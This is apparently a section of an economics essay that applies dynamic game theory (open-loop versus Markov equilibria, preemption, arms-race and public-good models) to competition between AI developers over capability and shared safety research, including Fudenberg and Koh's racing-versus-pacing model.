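Each developer gains by letting its rival see its first-round capability, whether or not the rival does the same, but both earn less when both are visible than when both are hidden. If only developer 1 is visible, it earns about 15,214, which is more than it earns when both are hidden, and developer 2 earns about 14,756. If developer 2 is visible, developer 1 earns 14,847 by being visible too, instead of 14,756 by staying hidden. A developer in such a race might therefore publicize its progress for the same reason that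 a firm announces a large factory.

### How easily the incentive disappears

An early lead can deter a rival's later investment only if the rival can still invest later. Genc and Zaccour (2013), in *Capacity Investments in a Stochastic Dynamic Game*, study a two-period game in which new capacity becomes productive only in the second period, when demand may be high or low. For two equal firms, they find that open-loop and Markov investment coincide in the cases they compare. They contrast this with Reynolds's game, in which investment takes effect immediately, and attribute the difference to the time it takes to build. But their firms also invest only once, so neither can respond to the other's capacity by building less in a later round.

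Genc and Zaccour cite an estimate that construction delays range from 13 to 86 months across industries. An AI developer that sees its rival's new data centre under construction can still change its own next order. The delay therefore weakens preemption but doesn't remove it, unless both developers have already placed all the orders that matter.

Uncertainty can weaken the incentive too. Spence warned that his conclusions might change if firms did not know how the market would grow, because an irreversible investment is riskier when demand may fall short. *Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis, 2011) quotes this warning and derives an equation for the value of a firm whose rival responds to its capital. In the model, a firm weighs the strategic benefit of an extra unit of capital against an uncertain return. An AI developer unsure whether its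 next model will attract customers might therefore give up a chance to preempt a rival.

### When a lead provokes the rival

The market race assumes that a developer has less to gain from capability when its rival has more. This makes sense if both sell to the same customers. It makes less sense if what a developer fears is falling behind. Consider another made-up race with the same two rounds, where developer i's payoff is

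−½(59 + ½Kⱼ − Kᵢ)² − ½kᵢ² − ½mᵢ²

Developer i's target capability is 59 plus half its rival's capability, so the target rises when the rival advances. The further the developer falls short of its target, the greater its loss. The payoffs are negative, so the developers try to keep their losses small.

When the developers cannot see what the other builds, each builds 29.5 units per round and loses about 1,305. When they can see it, each unit that developer 1 builds in the first round leads developer 2 to build an extra 2/15 of a unit in the second. This raises developer 1's target by 1/15 of a unit, so developer 1 gains less from building early. The same is true for developer 2, so each builds 28 units in the first round and 30 in the second. Each developer's total capability falls from 59 to 58, and its loss falls to 1,292.

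| | Neither sees the other | Each sees the other | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market race: capability per developer | 110 | 112 | 85.6 |
| Market race: payoff | 15,125 | 14,847 | 16,469 |
| Security race: capability per developer | 59 | 58 | 39.3 |
| Security race: payoff | −1,305 | −1,292 | −1,160 |

In both races, the developers build far more than they would if they could agree on a joint plan. Observing each other moves them slightly further from the joint optimum in the market race and slightly closer to it in the security race.

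The effect of observation depends on whether capability investments are *strategic substitutes*, where more investment by one developer leads the other to invest less, or *strategic complements*, where it leads the other to invest more. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on entry deterrence explains that best responses slope downwards for substitutes and upwards for complements. If a rival's capability hurts a developer and the two can observe each other's investments, the developer has a reason to build more when investments are substitutes and less when they are complements. The emissions of De Zeeuw's polluting countries act like substitutes. If the rival's investment helps the developer, as safety work may, the rule reverses and rivals can free-ride on each other.

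In equilibrium, each developer knows that taking a lead will make its rival speed up, so it has less reason to take one. If a lead came as a surprise, these reactions would make the race faster, as one might expect.

A modeller applying the rule has to look at later investment, because competition within a single period can be misleading. In their 2003 comparison of open-loop and Markov equilibria, Jun and Vives study firms that set prices and incur costs when they change their output. The firms' prices are strategic complements within a period, but their choices become strategic substitutes over time.

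The response can also differ between equilibria of the same game. In Steg's model of factory investment, simple strategies lead firms into a "preemption trap", where competition to build early reduces the net value of every new investment to zero. Steg also constructs equilibria in which extra investment by one firm causes the other to invest more, so neither wants to get ahead of schedule. These responses depend only on current capital, and profits and costs are the same as in the trap. So even someone who knew the payoffs exactly might not know whether a lead would make a rival invest less or more.

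### The arms race as a historical case

Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations in which each country's stock of weapons grows faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when it already has many of its own. Three coefficients measure a country's response to its rival ("defence"), the burden of its own weapons ("fatigue") and its standing hostility ("grievance"). Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races* that Richardson's models contain no choices.

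Differential games modeled arms spending as a choice. Brito's 1972 game used open-loop strategies. Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, let countries condition their spending on the state and showed that quadratic costs produce equations with the same structure as Richardson's. They suggested using the game to predict Richardson's coefficients. They published a second paper on the subject that year, *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*.

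A working paper by van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, compares the two kinds of strategy directly. Each country chooses between "guns and butter": weapons cost it consumption and leisure, and its security depends on how many more weapons it has than its rival. If both add the same number, neither becomes safer. With the constant terms left out and the cost of weapons rising from zero, country 1's payoff per unit of time is

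θ₃(a₁ − a₂) − ½θ₄(a₁ − a₂)² − ½θ₂g₁²

where a is the stock of weapons, g is spending on new ones, and the θs are positive constants. The squared difference makes each further weapon worth less to the country that is ahead and more to the country that is behind. Weapons wear out at the rate δ, and r is the discount rate.

In the open-loop equilibrium, each country's long-run spending is θ₃/[θ₂(r + δ)]. If countries can monitor each other's weapons, it falls to θ₃/[θ₂(r + δ) + P], where P is the positive solution of

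3P² + θ₂(r + 2δ)P − θ₂θ₄ = 0

The additional P comes from the rival's response. When a country buys one more weapon, its rival becomes less secure and buys more weapons in return, which reduces the first country's extra security. Each country expects this and so buys fewer weapons. The working paper concludes that countries should be encouraged to monitor each other's weapons.

Suppose that r and δ are both 5 percent a year, θ₂ and θ₃ are 1, and θ₄ is 0.045. P is then 0.1. Each country ends up with 200 weapons if neither can monitor the other and 100 if both can. Country 1's spending in the second case is

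g₁ = 5 + 0.1(a₂ − a₁)

The countries have equal stocks in the long run either way, so neither is less secure with 100 weapons than with 200, and the annual cost of each country's arms falls by three quarters. If they cooperated, they would stop buying weapons and let the existing ones wear out. Monitoring has a much larger effect here than in the two-round security race because the rival keeps responding to a weapon for as long as the weapon lasts.

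The published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990), also finds fewer arms and higher welfare under monitoring. But the result depends on how countries value a lead. If each extra weapon of advantage is worth the same as the last (θ₄ = 0), P is zero and monitoring has no effect. If neither country wants a lead (θ₃ = 0), both disarm whether or not they can monitor each other.

The payoff also leaves out war, whereas Fearon lets countries use their weapons as well as accumulate them. In one kind of Markov perfect equilibrium, two equal countries build up only until a sudden one-period "break-out" would no longer give either enough of an advantage. A smooth penalty for falling behind does not capture the value of a lead that could win a war, nor would it capture the value of an AI lead large enough to end the competition.

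An observer also cannot tell from spending alone which equilibrium countries are in. With the numbers above, spending along the open-loop path also satisfies a rule of the form g₁ = 10 + 0.12(a₂ − a₁). A country that starts behind therefore spends more and narrows the gap as if it were responding to its rival, although it is only following a plan it made from the starting stocks. An increase in spending by a lagging AI developer is similarly ambiguous unless it follows something the developer could not have anticipated.

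### Whether followers give up

Preemption is most effective if a rival that falls behind gives up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players competing for a prize that goes to the first to reach the finishing line. In this model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If the rival affects the winner at all, it does so only at the beginning of the race.

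Suppose the follower could overtake the leader only by spending more than the prize is worth. The follower will not try, so the leader can proceed at whatever pace is cheapest. In such a race, observation speeds up investment only while the outcome is undecided. Afterwards it slows investment, because the leader can see that nobody is chasing it and the follower can see that continuing is pointless.

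When technology is uncertain, the follower has some chance of catching up. In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

In these results, the response to an advance depends on who makes it. When the leader advances, the gap widens and the follower slows down, so the leader benefits from preempting. If the follower advances instead, the gap narrows and the leader speeds up, so the follower may do better to hide its progress. The same race can therefore contain both strategic substitutes and strategic complements.

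*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model in a laboratory and found that people did not behave quite as it predicts. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Doraszelski's model of accumulating knowledge, in which the follower can work harder than the leader, fits these results better than a model in which followers are soon discouraged.

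Followers in real industries may also retreat only after an expensive fight. In the early 1970s, DuPont had 40 percent of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and began building a plant twice the normal size to stop its rivals from expanding. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, cite this case and simulate similar contests between two firms. Both keep investing while their capacities are close. When one pulls ahead, the race ends and the firms begin to remove their excess capacity, starting with the loser.

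In these simulations, firms are more likely to enter a preemption race if they can recover some of their investment. Otherwise, they expect the race to leave them with permanent excess capacity, and they may avoid it. This qualifies the lesson of Spence's model, in which a firm's inability to shrink deters its rival. Besanko and colleagues think the ability to recover investment may explain why North American newsprint makers entered such races and British brick makers avoided them. Newsprint makers could convert their machines to make other kinds of paper, while brick kilns are hard to shut down safely.

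### Which race AI developers are in

AI developers make both recoverable and unrecoverable investments. A company can rent out computers it no longer needs, but it cannot recover what it spent on a training run. Given the simulations, a race to buy computing power is therefore more plausible than it would be if chips had no other use, while the money spent on training gives developers a reason to hesitate before entering.

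The profit function from the beginning, exp(αA₁ − βA₂), is closer to the market race. An advance by developer 2 cuts developer 1's current profit and the profit from its next advance by the same proportion. If research costs as much as before, developer 1 has less reason to invest. A developer's lead therefore discourages its rival from investing, which gives both developers an incentive to preempt. This discouraging effect disappears in the special case described earlier, where investment is free and the hazard depends only on how fast the developers advance.

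A developer might instead respond as the countries in the arms race do. Its investors might tolerate second place but withdraw their money if it fell two years behind, or its government might regard a large gap as a threat to national security. Each further loss of ground would then harm the developer more than the last, and it would therefore spend more when it saw a rival pull ahead. Developers who expected this response would have less reason to seek a lead, so better information about rivals would slow capability investment.

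How much a follower can still earn also matters. If the first developer to reach some level of capability takes the whole market, a distant follower has little to gain by continuing and may give up. If customers continue to buy from several developers, or if followers can copy the leader's methods cheaply, second place remains worth having and catching up is more attractive. A developer that built early to drive out its competitors may then have failed to do so and only made the danger arrive sooner.

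## The view that watching a rival reduces investment in shared safety

A developer loses when its rival becomes more capable, but it gains when its rival makes AI safer. If developer 2 finds and publishes a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, developer 1 can use the method without paying for the research. Developer 1 may then spend less on its own safety work, and developer 2, expecting this, has less reason to do the research. According to this view, developers do less safety work when they can see how much has already been done than when they fix their plans in advance.

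### Safety knowledge as a common stock

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that reduces danger at every later level of capability. In its illustrative scenario, devoting 5 percent of a lab's computing power to safety research for a year cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

Safety knowledge that developers share is a public good, and economists expect private companies to supply too little of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research consists mostly of intangible assets such as algorithms, whose benefits spill over to other companies more often than those of other assets. It suggests that companies do too little exploratory work, partly because the costs of safety research are fixed and upfront. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that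 many of the harms fall on third parties, which further weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. These reasons apply even if developers cannot see each other, so the question is whether observation makes the shortage worse.

Several recent models of the AI race cannot be used to test whether watching a rival reduces investment in shared safety, because the developers in them do not choose how much safety work to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives every player the same fixed rate of safety learning and leaves the choice of investment to later work. The argument rests on older work on voluntary contributions to public goods.

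### A game of closing the safety gap

A made-up game, which comes from none of these works, shows how the argument goes. Let x be the safety gap, the amount by which safety knowledge falls short of what existing AI systems require. Capability stays fixed, and the gap shrinks at the rate s₁ + s₂ as the two developers do safety work. Developer i wants to minimise

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) ½(qx² + sᵢ²) dt

where q measures how much the gap costs it. Let μ be the shadow price of safety work, or what developer 1 would save later if the gap were one unit smaller. The last unit of work costs s₁, so developer 1 sets s₁ = μ.

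Under fixed plans, developer 2's future work does not depend on the gap, and μ obeys

dμ/dt = rμ − qx

Suppose that both developers' plans keep their work proportional to the gap, so that s = kx. The gap then shrinks at the rate 2kx and μ at the rate 2k²x, and the equation becomes

2k² + rk − q = 0

Now suppose that developer 2 can see the gap and follows the Markov rule s₂ = px. If developer 1 closes one extra unit of the gap, developer 2 sees a smaller gap and does less work, so the gap gradually returns to what it would have been. The extra unit wears away at the rate p, and developer 1 takes this into account:

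dμ/dt = (r + p)μ − qx

If developer 1 follows the same rule, this gives

3p² + rp − q = 0

The best joint plan differs because it counts what both developers save. Replacing q with 2q in the open-loop equation gives s = Px, with

P² + rP/2 − q = 0

The three cases compare as follows when q = 1 and the discount rate is 0.1 a year. The costs are for a starting gap of 10.

| | Each developer's safety work | Years for the gap to halve | Cost to each developer |
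|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.975x | 0.36 | 24.4 |
| Fixed plans | 0.683x | 0.51 | 25.9 |
| Linear Markov rules | 0.561x | 0.62 | 28.0 |

Developers with fixed plans already invest too little in shared safety, because each ignores the benefit to the other. When they can observe each other, the loss more than doubles, from 1.5 to about 3.7 each. If the hazard rate were proportional to the gap, the accumulated hazard would be 22 percent higher than under fixed plans.

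When developer 2 watches developer 1, half of any extra safety work by developer 1 is undone in about 1.2 years. Developer 1 therefore behaves as it would under fixed plans with a discount rate of 66 percent a year instead of 10 percent. The same equivalence between a rival's response and impatience appeared in other games with linear rules.

With n developers, the 2 in the open-loop equation becomes n and the 3 in the Markov equation becomes 2n − 1. Five developers would halve the gap in 0.32 years under fixed plans and 0.42 years under Markov rules. More developers close the gap faster in either case, but observing one another slows them by a larger proportion, because each of five developers expects the other four to reduce their work in response to its own.

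### Contributions to public goods

Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, studied a game where people contribute to a stock over time. They found that free riding gets worse when contributions depend on the total so far, because each person can then free-ride on others' future contributions as well as their current ones.

Fujiwara, Mimura and Nôno (2002), in *A Composite Maximizing Problem for the Open-Loop Nash Strategies*, restate the model and confirm its open-loop result by a different method. Each of two players receives aK − bK² from a stock K and pays ½cu² to contribute at the rate u. The stock decays at the rate δ, as safety knowledge might if new AI systems made old methods obsolete. With open-loop plans, the stock settles at

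K = 2a / [δ(r + δ)c + 4b]

Solving the same game for linear Markov rules adds δv to the denominator, where v is the positive solution of

3v² + c(r + 2δ)v − 2bc = 0

Whenever b is positive, so is v, and the stock is therefore smaller when players respond to it, as Fershtman and Nitzan found. For example, with a = 1, b = 0.04, c = 1, δ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the stock settles at 9.1 under open-loop plans and 8.3 under Markov rules. The players' combined payoff would be highest at 10.5.

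The equation for v has the same form as the one for P in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race. In both games, players invest less because they expect their rival to respond, which benefits them when the investment is in weapons and harms them when it is in safety.

The result depends on diminishing returns. Developer 2 cuts its work in response to developer 1's only if developer 1's work makes the remaining danger less worth reducing. If b is zero, another unit of knowledge is worth the same however much there already is, so v is zero and observation makes no difference.

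Marsiliani and Renström later extended the result in *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy* by letting contributors save as well as give. The public good is still smaller without commitment if people consume more of both goods as they get richer. It is larger only if people spend less on private consumption as they get richer. That seems unlikely for most people and has no obvious counterpart among AI developers. In one of Marsiliani and Renström's examples, adding contributors eventually reduces the total supply of the public good, which does not happen in the safety-gap game.

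Asymmetry between players can reduce the inefficiency of contributing gradually, according to *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019), which studies two players who make irreversible contributions to a stock that changes randomly and tends to decline. The safety-gap game suggests one possible reason. If developer 1 bore the whole cost of the gap (q = 2) and developer 2 bore none of it, developer 1 would work alone and have nobody to wait for. The gap would halve in 0.51 years, as fast as with two equally concerned developers who had fixed their plans, but the total cost would be higher because one developer would do all the work.

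### When a visible contribution draws out another

Dockner and Nishimura, in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, reach the opposite conclusion to Fershtman and Nitzan. In their model, nobody contributes if people know only their own contributions. If everyone can see the total, there is an equilibrium in which all contribute and the stock reaches its efficient long-run level.

Much of the difference comes from what the models assume about the cost of contributing. In Fershtman and Nitzan's model, the first small contribution costs almost nothing, so everyone gives something. Dockner and Nishimura assume that every unit costs the same, and that this cost is always more than the giver's own benefit. Suppose that keeping an extra unit of safety knowledge for a year costs developer 1 0.3 in interest and depreciation but saves it only 0.2. Developer 1 would not pay for the unit alone. But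 if developer 2 follows a rule of contributing 0.1 more when the stock is one unit higher, that contribution covers the shortfall and developer 1 breaks even.

Such rules form an equilibrium because they leave each player indifferent about how much to give. Since players lose nothing by departing from the rules, the equilibrium is a weak basis for expecting AI developers to support each other's safety work. It does, however, refute the claim that observation always reduces contributions.

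Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, also find equilibria in which people essentially complete a project while seeing only the total contributed. They must have similar preferences and enough time, and must be patient or able to contribute at short intervals. Their contributions can depend on the totals in all earlier periods, which is more than a Markov strategy allows.

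Even the game with quadratic costs has nonlinear Markov equilibria that are better for everyone than the linear one. Itaya and Shimomura find nonlinear strategies under which one person's contribution leads others to give more. *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2020) finds that the only continuous equilibrium in its public-good game is worse for the players than any other. The 0.561 in the table is therefore a prediction about developers who use linear rules.

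### Secrecy and commitment

A developer cannot keep a safety method secret to discourage free riding and still have it protect rivals, because rivals must know about the method to use it. The developer could hide its safety budget for a while, but it would reveal the resulting knowledge by adding it to the common stock.

Fixed plans are therefore better defended as a form of commitment. If both developers could bind themselves to safety budgets for several years, neither could respond to the other's progress by cutting its own safety spending. In the safety-gap game, this would reduce each developer's cost from 28.0 to 25.9, even if both still chose their budgets selfishly. A promise that a developer can withdraw once the gap begins to close would not have this effect.

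### When a provider's work replaces its customers' work

Companies that build products on another company's AI model can also rely on that company's safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one model provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety data to collect and then bargains with the firms over fees. Each firm can add its own data to make its version of the model safer.

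If the provider collects n units of data and a firm collects k, the firm's product is as safe as k + n^ρ units of the firm's own data would make it. The exponent ρ is between zero and one because the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's task. The firm's best choice is

k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

where kₘ is the amount it would want if it had to rely entirely on its own data.

Suppose that kₘ is 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider collects 2,500 units, they are worth 50 to each firm, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 10,000, they are worth 100, and the firms invest nothing. Up to 10,000 units, the provider's work saves the firms money but makes their products no safer, so a regulation that raised the provider's data from 2,500 to 8,100 units would leave safety unchanged. Beyond 10,000, the firms have no investment left to cut, so further work by the provider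 increases safety.

Total safety never falls in this model, but it does fall in the safety-gap game when developers watch each other. Here, a firm responds to the provider's work by adding whatever safety is still worth adding, and it doesn't wait for the provider to do more because the provider makes no later contribution. The provider knows that firms will cut back in response to its investment, but it still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model. If many firms pay, the provider may collect so much data that they don't need to collect any themselves.

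The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what its work is worth. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, both sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is one half, and the firms still do some safety work. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

The model covers failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophic risk. It applies more directly to companies in a supply chain than to two frontier developers, who choose their safety work repeatedly and can each wait for the other to act.

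### Safety work that protects only its maker

The user firms in Tsoy's model invest more than would maximise industry profit. A firm's data makes only its own product safer, which lowers its costs and lets it take sales from competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between firms. With five firms selling moderately similar products (Tsoy's γ = 0.5) and accident costs inversely proportional to the data, each firm would want 53 percent more safety than the industry optimum, before counting the provider's contribution.

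Rivalry increases investment in safety when the developer that invests gains customers or has lower accident costs. Developers may invest even more if they can observe each other's investment. If a developer's reputation for safety draws customers from its rival and discourages the rival from competing on safety, each has a reason to invest early and publicize its safety tests, as in the market race for capability. But developers working to win customers will favour preventing the failures that customers notice.

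Free riding also disappears if each developer's work protects only itself. In the safety-gap game, two developers with separate gaps and no shared knowledge would each work at a rate of 0.951 times their own gap, whether or not they could see each other. This rate is far higher than 0.561, but each gap would still take 0.73 years to halve because neither developer would benefit from the other's work.

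A shared disaster falls between these cases. Suppose the developers keep their safety methods secret, but a disaster caused by either would ruin both. Let H₁ and H₂ be the hazards that their systems accumulate over a dangerous period, after which the developers collect their profits if they have survived. Both survive with probability e^(−H₁ − H₂). If H₁ and H₂ are each 0.69, this probability is 25 percent, and developer 1 can raise it by 1.8 percentage points by cutting H₁ by a tenth. If developer 2 first halves H₂, the same cut raises it by 2.5 points. Developer 1's safety work is more valuable in the second case because developer 2 is less likely to ruin them both.

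Seeing a rival become safer can encourage a developer to do more safety work, even though safety work by either benefits both. Free riding grows worse only if the rival's work replaces the developer's own, as it can when they share methods.

Watching a rival does not always reduce investment in safety, even when safety knowledge is shared. If each new method reduces the total accumulated hazard H by 1 percent, it raises the probability of survival by about 0.01He^(−H). This is 0.35 percentage points when the probability of disaster is 75 percent, 0.37 points at 63 percent, and 0.22 points at 25 percent. Each contribution makes the next more valuable when the probability of disaster is above 63 percent, and less valuable when it is below. The probabilities of 75 and 25 percent that Gan considers for development at full speed are on opposite sides of this threshold. Observation is therefore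 most likely to weaken shared safety work once the danger is moderate and developers can see that someone else is already reducing it.

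## The view that watching a rival makes restraint possible

A developer that holds back alone gives up profit and may not make anyone safer, because its rival can still cause a disaster. It has more reason to hold back if it can check that its rival is doing the same. Developers that can observe each other can each make their restraint conditional on the other's, which they cannot do if their plans are fixed in advance.

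Fudenberg and Koh work out this argument in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The developers in their model choose only how fast to advance, so the argument doesn't involve free riding on safety work.

### A race against a moving threshold

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. The *safety threshold* X is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle without risk of disaster. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, so the capability of a developer that stays at top speed eventually exceeds it.

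The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced developer. Let D be the amount by which its capability exceeds the threshold. When D is zero or negative, there is no risk. When D is positive, disaster strikes both developers at a hazard rate λ(D), which is either constant or rises with D, but never at an increasing pace. Developer i's profit is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), as before.

In the paper, *racing* means developing at speed 1, and *pacing* means developing at speed g, the speed at which the threshold advances. A developer can also *pause*, at speed 0.

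Suppose both developers start level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace forever, they are never in danger and each one's profit grows at the rate g(α − β). Per unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If they race forever, profit grows at the full rate α − β, but they live with a hazard:

R = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λₑ]

Here λₑ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would give perpetual racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may vary with distance above the threshold. If the actual hazard doesn't vary, λₑ equals it.

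With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λₑ). The unit of time is arbitrary, but if the discount rate of 3 stands for 12 percent a year, one unit is 25 years. Joint racing then makes profit grow by 4 percent a year, and a hazard of 0.5 is 2 percent a year.

### What a pacing strategy has to specify

A racing strategy is easy to describe because it prescribes top speed in every state. A pacing strategy must also specify what to do when the developers are not level or not on the threshold.

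When the two developers are level, both race if they are below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because by waiting they would stay in danger for too long and lose too much growth. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.7, they pause only if they are no more than about 0.035 above the threshold. Two developers racing from the threshold would pass that limit after 0.07 units of time, or about 21 months if the discount rate is 12 percent a year, and neither would then want to go back.

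A developer that is behind races until it catches up, which adds no danger because the leader's capability sets the hazard. The leader can keep racing, or it can *accommodate* the follower by pacing on the threshold, or pausing above it, until they are level. A leader with a small lead close to the threshold loses little by giving it up, but a leader far above the threshold races forever. If the hazard is constant, the leader accommodates either immediately or never. If the hazard rises with distance, the leader may race for a while first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader races briefly and then pauses, the follower draws level during the pause, and both wait for the threshold before pacing together.

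This strategy depends only on the current state, yet it works as a threat. If one developer speeds up from the pacing path, it opens a gap, and its rival sees the gap and races. The rival doesn't need to remember the departure because the state reflects it. The strategy is also forgiving, since the developers go back to pacing if they are later level on the threshold.

### Two cutoffs

Theorem 1 compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and no Markov perfect equilibrium has level developers pacing along the threshold forever. At and between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both Markov perfect equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every state is not. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

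The lower cutoff is the growth that both developers give up by pacing. Profit grows at α − β when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so pacing lowers growth by (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard by λₑ. If the hazard falls by less than growth does, pacing cannot last, because either developer can get at least the racing payoff R by racing on its own. Its rival can go no faster, so the racer's speed determines the hazard for both, and a slower rival only leaves the racer with more profit.

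The upper cutoff comes from the case where developer 1 is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and developer 2 races whatever happens. Developer 1's profit grows at α − β if it races and at gα − β if it paces. Pacing therefore reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is more than if both developers paced, because developer 2 doesn't slow down too. Pacing still keeps developer 1 safe until developer 2 catches up. Once the hazard is above (1 − g)α, this safe interval is worth more than the lead, and developer 1 slows down.

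Always racing then fails as a Markov perfect equilibrium because it isn't a best reply in a state that two tied developers never reach if both keep racing. From a tie, racing remains a best reply to a rival that always races, however high the hazard. Slowing down would reduce a developer's profit while its rival kept adding to the danger at the same rate. The theorem therefore rules out always racing as an equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't by itself rule out every equilibrium in which tied developers race.

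The lower cutoff is hard to meet in a fast-growing industry. Suppose that joint racing would make each developer's profit grow 40 percent a year and that safety advances half as fast as capability can. Pacing then lowers annual growth by 20 percentage points, so it requires an effective hazard of at least 0.2 a year, or roughly an 18 percent chance of disaster in the first year under a constant hazard. But profit could not grow at 40 percent forever, and the model's formulas give finite values only if developers discount the future faster than profit grows. If growth would eventually slow anyway, pacing would postpone much of the profit without losing it, and a lower hazard might be enough.

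### A slowdown that the rival does not match

Between the cutoffs, both developers would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. To illustrate this, Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope that makes λₑ equal to 0.9. The other numbers are the same as in the example. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10.

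If the leader races immediately, its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of current profit. If it paces instead, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat, because its own progress adds as much as the follower's takes away, and this period is worth about 0.150. Discounting multiplies the value of everything afterward by 0.549. If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader resumes racing too, and its total payoff is 0.3396. Pacing gives the leader some safety but loses it the lead, and its payoff is slightly lower than if it had raced immediately.

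If the rival starts pacing once it draws level, play after that point is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the total rises to 0.370, so the leader should slow down. The same observed action, pacing while the follower closes in, can therefore be right or wrong depending on what the follower will do when it catches up. With a lead of more than about 0.29, even a cooperative follower would take too long to catch up, and the leader would do better by racing forever than by accommodating immediately.

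Observing a rival therefore makes restraint possible between the cutoffs but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to race, both will race, and both expectations will be correct.

### The same race with fixed plans

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not solve the game in open-loop strategies, but the comparison takes only a few lines if the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Suppose that developer 2 has fixed a plan to pace forever. If developer 1 races, its profit after t units of time is exp(αt − βgt) times what it was at the start, and its payoff is

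1 / (r − α + βg + λ)

The value of pacing is 1/(r − gα + gβ), so developer 1 is willing to pace only if λ ≥ (1 − g)α. Developer 1 now gives up the full (1 − g)α by pacing, because developer 2 will not respond to a departure from pacing by speeding up and taking back part of developer 1's gain.

If developer 2 has instead fixed a plan to race, developer 1's best reply from a tie is also to race, for the reason already given. Racing is therefore an open-loop equilibrium at every hazard level, while pacing is one only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

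The table gives developer 1's payoff when each developer chooses once, at the start, between pacing forever and racing forever.

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | 1 races, 2 paces | 1 paces, 2 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the developers prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so by their own payoffs joint racing is not a problem. At 0.7, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.370, although both would get 0.400 by pacing. At 1.2, each prefers to match the other's choice.

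Observation changes the middle row. A developer that stops pacing no longer gets 0.455, because its rival sees this and races, leaving the first developer with 0.370. That is less than the 0.400 it gets from pacing, so it keeps pacing. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In general, observation adds a pacing equilibrium for hazards from (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α, a band of width (1 − g)β, and racing remains an equilibrium there.

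The width of the band depends on β, which measures how much one developer's capability reduces the other's profit. If β were zero, a rival that raced in response would not reduce the first developer's profit, and the two cutoffs would coincide. Competition therefore makes the punishment effective, though it also makes a lead valuable.

This bears on a disagreement about what kind of game the AI race is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that acceleration by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium, although coordinated restraint would be better for all. It adds that companies and governments see falling behind as certain and immediate, but disaster as only possible and distant. The equilibrium claim holds in the table when plans are fixed and the hazard is 0.7, but it fails in the same race once each developer can see the other's capability and respond. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's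 Dilemma* argues that public discussion takes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma for granted. The table partly supports this criticism, since only one of its three rows is a prisoner's dilemma, and that one depends on the developers being unable to react.

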